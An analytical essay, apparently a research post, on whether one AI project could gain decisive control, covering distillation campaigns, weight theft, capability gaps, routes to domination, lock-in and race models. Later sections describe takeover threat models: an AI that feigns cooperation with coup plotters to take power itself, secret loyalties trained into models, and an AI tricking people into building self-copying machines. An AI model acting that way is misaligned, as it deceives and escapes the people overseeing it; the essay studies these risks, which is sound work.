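In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies said it had significantly shortened development times and cut costs. They called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

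These accounts come from the companies' competitors and from a rival government, and China has rejected the accusations. The advisory also contains at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. There is much better evidence that large-scale copying took place than of how much it helped. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but said the company could not quantify them precisely.

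Klein said that distillation lets competitors extract abilities a model gained through reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trying tasks and getting feedback. Companies now spend heavily on this kind of training. Qian cites an estimate that all training after a model's first, general stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and would use 55% by late 2026. A competitor that learns from the finished model gets some of the benefit without paying for all the trial and error.

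Distillation involves a delay, however, because the competitor has to wait until the stronger model is available, then collect its answers and train on them. The competitor can shorten its lag this way, but it can't take the lead through distillation alone. The delay would matter more if progress sped up, since the leader would improve more in the same number of weeks.

Even extensive copying can leave a large gap. According to the American agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Anthropic restricts what Fable will do in harmful cyber tasks, which limits what a competitor can copy, so this isn't a clean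 test of distillation.

Companies can also use a rival's AI to do research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to study new model architectures, and the American agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent to write software. When this happens, the leader's progress speeds up its rivals' work even if they never train on its AI's answers. Hanson had this kind of feedback outside the project in mind. The effect is strongest when the AI on sale is nearly as good as the one the developer uses itself.

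Developers can ban suspicious accounts, but they have less control over conversations that legitimate customers have already had. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying records of such conversations. An improvement can also reach a company that never dealt with its inventor. According to American agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The article also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's later Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

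### Stolen and published weights

A model's parameters, often called its weights, are enough to run it, so a thief who copied the leader's weights would immediately have the leader's current AI. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than nine days, and its security staff would have a much better chance of noticing.

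There is little public evidence about how well leading companies protect their models' weights. Someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model online in 2023, about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. A company can protect a model more easily if it doesn't share the weights with outsiders. Other secrets are also at risk. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI technology.

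Stolen weights don't include the data and methods that produced them, so the thief would start to fall behind again unless it could keep improving the model. This matters less if the stolen AI can do AI research, because the thief would then have the same artificial researchers as the leader, though only as many as its chips could run. Theft is also one of the few ways improvements could spread fast enough to matter in a takeoff lasting weeks.

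Some developers voluntarily publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run and modify these open-weight models, and the developers cannot take them back. Most of the best ones in 2026 were Chinese. Open-weight models help a leader's rivals only indirectly, because the leaders keep their own best models closed. A release mainly raises the minimum that every other project can start from. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer matched the best AI from a year or less before.

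Developers may publish fewer weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observed that Chinese developers seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models private. Alibaba, for example, sold access to Qwen 3.6 Plus but did not publish its weights.

### How far apart the developers are

The leading companies are very close by public measures. GPT-4 was the top model on Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year, according to The Decoder. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The last column compares each model, on its release date, with the models that other companies had already released.

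| Developer | Best-scoring model | Release date | Score | Behind another company at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | In the lead |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | In the lead for two weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | About eight weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | About two months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | About five months |

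Each score has an uncertainty range of more than ten points, so the order of the four American companies could easily be different. Meta's result is some evidence that a rich company can catch up quickly by hiring its competitors' staff, but Meta also had about a million H100-equivalents.

People who compare chatbots' answers see even smaller differences. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Anthropic had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and DeepSeek 1,424. If the points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61%. But most users don't ask questions that would show which AI is better at research.

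These small gaps could exist even if improvements don't leak, because companies with similar numbers of chips, similar staff and the same published research might make the same discoveries independently. Rivals keep up whether they copy an improvement or rediscover it, so the distinction matters little to the argument about a single winner. It matters more for policy, because better security can prevent only copying.

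Open-weight models are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no AI was significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average gap was three months.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI, have made similar comparisons. Both matched the abilities of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, to those of older American models.

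| What was compared | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber ability | June 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber ability | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
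| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The measurements don't show a clear trend. AISI had found a larger gap in cyber ability, 6 to 10 months, for earlier open-weight models. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best American one on the LiveBench tests (81.1 to 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Scores on a test like this can converge because the best models have few points left to gain, so the 3% gap doesn't show how many months apart the developers are.

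By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, mainly because of stronger defences against distillation and tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Both changes happened around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much distillation had been helping. On another index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one scored 47, but the compilers had recently changed their method, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

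### Why the real lead may be larger

Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that releases its own models immediately and is four months behind the public version is seven months behind the private one. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, but Anthropic's competitors may also have some. The hidden part of one company's lead over another is therefore only the difference in how long they hold models back.

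Epoch AI's four-month estimate also uses a lenient test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. The model passes if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the statistical samples Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rises to six months. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At OpenAI's pace in that period, an open-weight developer would need considerably longer than four months to reach the current frontier.

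Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on. Public tests appear to understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference may instead come from technical faults at the outside hosting companies that testers often use to run open models, which can lower the scores.

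None of these measures directly shows how good a company is at producing the next model, which also depends on its chips, its records of past experiments and the tools it has built for its researchers. Two companies whose public models are equally good could improve their models at very different speeds. The difference would show up in test scores only later, and the delay would be longer if the faster company kept its new models private.

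### How companies could keep more to themselves

If AI becomes very good at AI research, a company will have a stronger reason to keep it private. Selling access brings in money for more chips, but it also gives rivals a research assistant and a source of training data. Yudkowsky's argument about the five-second trick applies in a weaker form. The faster a company can turn one improvement into further improvements, the more it gains from keeping that improvement to itself, and the less a few extra months of sales are worth.

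Companies can also restrict access to a model without withdrawing it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners. By September the company had seen no attempts to distil that model or its successor, Mythos 5, although seven Chinese developers had targeted its public models. Some attempts may have escaped its notice. Still, restricting access makes distillation harder because competitors cannot easily get the model's answers to copy, and a company can monitor a few hundred known customers more closely than millions.

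Some improvements are hard to use elsewhere even if they leak. Code optimized for one type of chip may need a lot of work before it runs well on another, as DeepSeek is finding while it moves its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Methods that help only in the largest training runs are of little use to a company that can't afford such runs. An algorithm discovered by one company's AI may also depend on other unpublished changes to the company's systems. These obstacles recreate some of the incompatibility Yudkowsky saw in 2013, although all the systems are now language models.

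Governments could also reduce leakage. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that the choice between a local and a global takeoff might be close enough for policy to decide it. In its paper on China, Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give American AI a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with "at least several months" in May 2026. Anthropic would benefit from those policies, so its estimate deserves some caution. The policies would do little to give one American developer a lead over another, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all buy the best chips, and their staff can change jobs without leaving California. A single winner among them would need to keep its improvements from companies that are only weeks behind.

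## From a lead in capability to lasting control

A project that gets far ahead and keeps its improvements secret still has only a very capable AI in some data centres, many of which may belong to other companies. To decide the future, the project has to turn that capability into control that others can't resist or undo. Most proposals for doing this involve machines that build other machines molecule by molecule, new weapons, faster economic growth, or influence over people and governments.

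*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking what materials each route to lasting control needs and how long someone would have to control the AI to use it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A rogue employee might control the AI for a few hours, and a group of mutinous officers for a few days. Both periods are too short for a route that needs new factories.

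### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk contains the fastest proposal. In his scenario, an AI that can predict how proteins fold uses this ability to design proteins that work together as simple machines. It orders them from commercial laboratories and persuades or tricks someone into combining them. Those machines build better ones, until the AI can change the physical world on a large scale at its own speed. He imagined this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have over 19,000 years of thinking time in that week, and Yudkowsky expected it to find a better plan than his.

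Events have since tested part of this. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could. Six years later nobody has built a molecular factory, so protein folding was evidently not the main obstacle. Predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working machine out of proteins. AlphaFold was not a general intelligence, and a superintelligence might still manage the design.

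Laboratory work would probably take most of the time. If each batch of molecules takes three days to make and test, the AI gets about two rounds of results a week, however fast it thinks. A design that needs 50 rounds would take five months. Accurate simulations could reduce the number of rounds, but the AI would first have to check the simulations against real measurements.

Once one self-copying machine worked, the number of machines could grow very fast, and bacteria show that such machines are possible. If the first machine weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and the machines copied themselves every hour, there would be about a tonne of them after 60 doublings, or two and a half days, provided they had enough raw material and could get rid of their heat. How long this route would take therefore depends almost entirely on how long it takes to build the first working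 machine, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Weapons

Cyberattacks need the least equipment, which is why Chan and colleagues worried about them most. Other new weapons must be tested and manufactured, and armed forces must learn to use them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity. These took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than whether it had invented them.

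A project seeking world domination would also have to deal with nuclear-armed countries. It might try to locate all their missiles and submarines, or cut the links between those weapons and the leaders who command them. AI could help by combining data from many sensors and detecting faint traces of a submarine's movement. It could equally help the side that is hiding, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate submarines. The Modern War Institute expects any advantage in this contest to be short-lived and hard to measure.

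A project might build everything it thought it needed within months and still not know whether it would work. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with two researchers on AI and nuclear deterrence, points out that nobody can rehearse a first strike or a large cyberattack against the real target. Even an attack that destroyed 95% of a force of 300 warheads would still leave 15.

### The American nuclear monopoly

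The best-known case of a large technological lead that did not bring world domination is the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949.

At first the Americans could do much less with the bomb than people assumed. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter from a book on how states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, reports that the United States had 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so 50 would have taken 25 days. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target, and half of the 303 runs missed by more than three kilometres.

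The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, which American intelligence thought could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American war plans called for the army to retreat first, then for a slow atomic bombing campaign. Planners did not expect the bombing to defeat the Soviet Union without a large ground army as well.

The monopoly probably did restrain Stalin. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, gave up his demands on Turkey over the Black Sea straits, and accepted Truman's refusal to let him occupy part of Japan. In 1948 he blockaded the Western-occupied parts of Berlin, but when the Americans got round the blockade, he accepted defeat instead of starting a war. The chapter attributes some of this caution to the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed it during the Berlin crisis.

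American leaders also held back by choice. According to Gentile, a historian of American air power, the idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union was widespread after 1945, but supporters were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the military, firmly supported such a war. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suspects that the United States had a decisive advantage and did not use it. That is hard to believe of 1946, when the country had nine warheads. It is more plausible of 1949, but the American monopoly ended that August, just as the arsenal was becoming large enough to matter.

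Some of this applies to AI. An invention gives its owner little power until there is enough of it and people know how to use it, and rivals work hard to catch up in the meantime. The leader also has to know how much time it has. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American planners trying to forecast when their nuclear monopoly would end, because decisions on diplomacy and demobilisation depended on it. They learned quickly when it was over, because American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test. The Modern War Institute notes that there will probably be no such signal when someone first builds a superintelligence.

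The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly fails in other ways. An advanced AI might help design a better AI, run the factories and plan the campaign, none of which a bomb can do, so the delay between invention and use could be much shorter. The American lead also lost much of its value once the Soviet Union had a few bombs of its own, but if AI progress accelerates, a rival that reaches the leader's old level may be further behind than ever. And the American restraint came from particular people in a democracy, so we can infer little from it about what a small group of plotters would do with a similar advantage, and almost nothing about what an AI with goals of its own would do.

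### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader in AI might gain lasting control without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce over 99% of the world's output just by growing faster. It could then have a decisive strategic advantage without breaking any international rules. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and calls the whole essay speculative.

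Ordinary growth doesn't have this effect. If two economies start at A and B and both grow at rate g, the larger one's share after time t is

Ae^(gt) ÷ (Ae^(gt) + Be^(gt)) = A ÷ (A + B).

If two economies grow at the same rate, the growth terms cancel and each one's share of their combined output stays the same. American output is about eight times Britain's, and in that case it would remain so.

Davidson expects advanced AI to change this. Today a country can't use its output to make more workers quickly. If AI and robots could do every job, it could build more of them, they would produce more output, and that output would pay for still more of them. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

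Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large also grows twice as fast.

Suppose two self-contained economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005, so the larger one grows at 3% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its annual growth rate | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
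| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy almost triples, and its people could be much richer than before, but they would have only 2% of the total. If both economies had kept growing at 3%, the shares would still be 60% and 40%. The larger economy's curve has its vertical asymptote a few months after year 33.

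An economic lead would widen by the same mechanism as a lead in software. According to a footnote in Forethought's essay, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and if they are right, the argument's starting assumption is false.

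#### Trade and raw materials

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the comparison should be between trading blocs, not between self-sufficient countries as in the simple version. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

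Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the present ratio of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3, giving the United States about 72% of world output. The same rise would give China two thirds. America and its allies together already have more than half. But the British precedent is less encouraging than the eightfold rise suggests, because that rise took generations, and by the First World War the United States and Germany had both overtaken Britain in industry, partly by adopting its methods.

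No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to work out how to make the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the same share of world output, and the loss could be brief. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and less than seven weeks if it doubles every month. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

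Raw materials are a harder case. Enough research might replace ASML, but it can't create cobalt or rare earth deposits. A leader without its own deposits would need substitutes, recycling or suppliers willing to keep selling to a country that planned to leave them behind.

#### Followers

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that followers can catch up by copying, as Japan and later China did. Software leaks in the same ways companies' models already do, and physical products are even harder to protect because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

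The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because they would earn the most by combining their AI with factories, workers and materials in other countries. In Davidson's example, workers in a German factory build better robots with instructions from American AI. If several American companies compete for the factory's business, most of the profit may stay in Germany. The robots are also in Germany, as are the next robots they build. A government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many such sales, which would make its own citizens poorer in the short run.

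In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader replied that leaks would become much rarer once AIs did all the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a virtual company of AIs in a data centre. The reader thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could easily outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a good answer about research secrets, but it doesn't apply to the German factory, whose owner has the finished robots and can study them. Copying the robots would still take time, and if technology were improving fast enough, the copies would be obsolete by the time they were ready.

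A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can unite and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, whose government could prevent half of its economy from breaking away, or a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy.

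He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would do this. America's controls on chip exports are a small step in that direction. A group that had seized power in a coup might go much further, because it would care less about its citizens' lost income.

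#### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would control far more than today's entire world economy. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only about 60% of these resources, in which case expanding into space would not increase its share. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

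Space might matter more for keeping a lead than for getting one. If technology eventually reaches a limit, the leader stops improving and the followers catch up. But a leader that had 90% of world output at its peak could use that output to claim 90% of the solar system before then. It would keep its larger share of energy and materials even after its technological advantage disappeared.

#### A single company

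A company would have a much harder task than a country. Davidson describes a company that first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips or sabotaging its rivals, and then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ends. He values that capital at about $400 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

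In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of such equipment and has nine months. If the equipment doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end. Both the starting amount and the doubling rate are generous. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need about 25 years to spend $1 trillion on computing. To double monthly, robots, factories, mines and power stations would have to produce a complete second set of themselves every month, while a single new chip factory takes years to build.

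Davidson originally estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the nine doublings would take about nine years, and rivals would almost certainly have comparable AI by then. He later added that the estimate should start from the much more capable AI that might exist after a software intelligence explosion, which made rapid doubling more plausible to him. He still calls the company scenario unlikely. The company would also have to become an industrial power while a government with strong reasons to intervene could see what it was doing.

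### Political power

A project could seek control through persuasion without building factories. A company whose AI already talks to hundreds of millions of people could try to influence voters, or advise officials until they depended on it. But human institutions would slow this down, since elections happen every few years and a legislature may take months to pass a law. The control also might not last, because people who have been persuaded can change their minds and rivals would have persuasive AI too.

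*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes a more direct way to take over a country. Anyone trying to seize power illegally today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do these people's jobs removes that protection. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys the leader personally, even against the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that model might pass it on to later models and eventually to the systems a government uses. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

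How long this would take depends on how much work the state has already given to AI. Replacing the software in existing military systems might take weeks or months, while replacing most soldiers with robots would take years of manufacturing. If a government has already automated its military for its own reasons, plotters can take over what it built. Success would give them only one country, and they would still need one of the other routes to control the world.

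Whether the plotters or the AI end up in charge depends on the AI's loyalty. If it was only pretending to cooperate, they will have helped it gain power that nobody can take away. Nuclear weapons never posed this problem, because a bomb has no goals of its own.

An AI could seize power for itself, or its owner could use it to seize power, and these two dangers partly call for different safeguards. Making the AI obey its owner perfectly prevents the first, but also means it would help the owner seize power. An AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, including the company that made it, protects against both, provided the refusal is genuine and nobody can train it away.

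A commenter on Forethought's work argues that attempts by people to seize power using AI would also make a takeover by AI more likely. Plotters have to trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to supervise it, so a disloyal AI would have an excellent opportunity to act. If the AI handed power to the plotters anyway, that would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient, but nobody could be sure of this beforehand.

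### Whether control would last

Conquerors have often gained great power and lost it within a generation or two. Leaders die, their successors want something else, subjects rebel, and neighbours become stronger. For one project to decide the long-term future, its control would have to survive all this.

Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable". It would have no outside rivals, and surveillance, reliable lie detection or even mind control could let it stop internal challenges before they became dangerous. Some of the processes that now limit bad government would also disappear. Today, a state that ruins its economy can lose a war, lose its people to emigration or learn from better-run neighbours, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. He also said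 that widespread encryption might work against central control by making it harder for an authority to see what people are doing.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years. An AI doesn't have to age, and an institution could store its goals, along with complete copies of the minds that understand them, in many places. It could regularly compare the copies and repair any damage. If one of its AIs began to change, the institution could restart it from an earlier version.

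Keeping more copies greatly reduces the risk of corruption. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and once a year the institution replaces every copy with the majority version. With three copies, a majority would be corrupt about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, that falls to about once in two billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, as they might if hardware faults in different places caused the damage.

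The method would fail if every copy contained the same mistake. Preserving the text of a goal also doesn't settle how to apply it to situations its writers never imagined. The institution could ask the stored minds, but they might misunderstand a new situation, or their conclusions might depend on who explained it to them. Courts have the same difficulty when they apply a constitution centuries after its adoption, even though the text is perfectly preserved.

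Successors are a second source of change. An institution that wants to keep improving must at some point hand its work to more capable AI, and at each handover it must make sure, as its human designers had to, that the new system has the right goals. If each handover had a 99.9% chance of preserving the goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand handovers. The institution could reduce the risk by testing each successor for a long time, or by stopping once it judged itself capable enough. Only an institution without serious rivals could stop without risking being overtaken, so lock-in is much more plausible for a singleton than for one power among several.

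Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up and defend. A single project might reach the same position by force, but it would have to build its system of control quickly, probably with AI that nobody had tested for long. The argument also requires AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it. Without this, the future might still be locked in, but to goals that nobody chose.

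Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether such permanence is possible, since an agency may be unable to prevent every threat to itself. It defines an inevitable threat as one that will eliminate the agency whatever it does, though perhaps only after a delay. This is a fair objection to the word "perpetually", but a delay of a billion years would make no practical difference to anyone living under a singleton.

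Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this century could shape the very long-term future, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that Hanson had criticised it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail. It makes a good case that no known technical limit rules out lasting control, which is a much weaker claim than that the first project to get ahead would achieve it.

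### Influence without domination

The first project could also greatly affect the future without controlling it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make many important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Examples include who owns resources in space and how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. A company or country a year ahead during that period could propose the first rules, set technical standards that others had to follow, and decide what its widely used AI would refuse to do.

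The United States in the 1940s is a better example of lasting influence than of domination. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) says the atomic bomb gave the country unparalleled international influence, followed by an arms race that put it in greater danger than ever before. Much of its lasting influence had other sources. It led the design of the International Monetary Fund in 1944 and the United Nations in 1945, and representatives had signed the agreements for both before the first atomic test. Both organisations still exist, more than 75 years after the nuclear monopoly ended. The Americans had to bargain with their allies over the rules, and with the Soviet Union over the United Nations, so they did not get everything they wanted.

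## How rivals and governments could stop one project from deciding the outcome

The last premise of the argument is that nobody stops the leading project. Many people would have strong reasons to try, and what they do depends partly on whether they believe the argument. Even if the argument is wrong, people who believe the first project will decide everything have a reason to hurry, and those who expect to lose have a reason to attack the leader or seek an agreement with it.

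### How a race makes caution expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. Skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small.

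A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all teams choose the same level of safety. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
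2. It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ ÷ (en),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

If everyone's skill is public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill, s the leader's safety level, and e the enmity between the teams. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so its AI would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, which is the better choice as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If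 e is 1 and Δ is 0.3, that level is only 0.3.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many others. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

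In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger surprisingly increases when teams know more about each other. But the teams in the model do not negotiate. The paper mentions that an agreement could keep teams from neglecting safety to get ahead, and teams can hardly check whether others are keeping an agreement without information about them. Published figures on AI progress could therefore intensify a race or help to end it.

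The model also assumes that the first AI is extremely powerful. It describes how teams behave if they believe there will be a single winner, but gives no reason to think they are right.

### The case for racing and its critics

When competitors know each other's skill, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024) to argue that the United States should race to superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. He wanted democracies to get it first, with enough of a lead over China to leave time for safety work. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI.

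*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of why a government might race even if it takes the dangers seriously. In the example, American leaders believe there is a 10% chance they will lose control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the second outcome as disastrous as the first, whether or not China can control its superintelligence, so building looks like the smaller risk. But the 20% would fall if China held back too, and an agreement that brought it below 10% would reverse the decision.

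Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the project finished. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to provide that advantage, because otherwise other countries could keep up. Sudden improvement would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. And if the project did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over China, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to protect.

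Secrecy does not solve the problem. Rivals can keep up by stealing the project's work if their spies can get in, and they have more reason to attack if their spies can't. A rival that expected to win the race might not attack, but it would expect to win only if the race were very close, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety.

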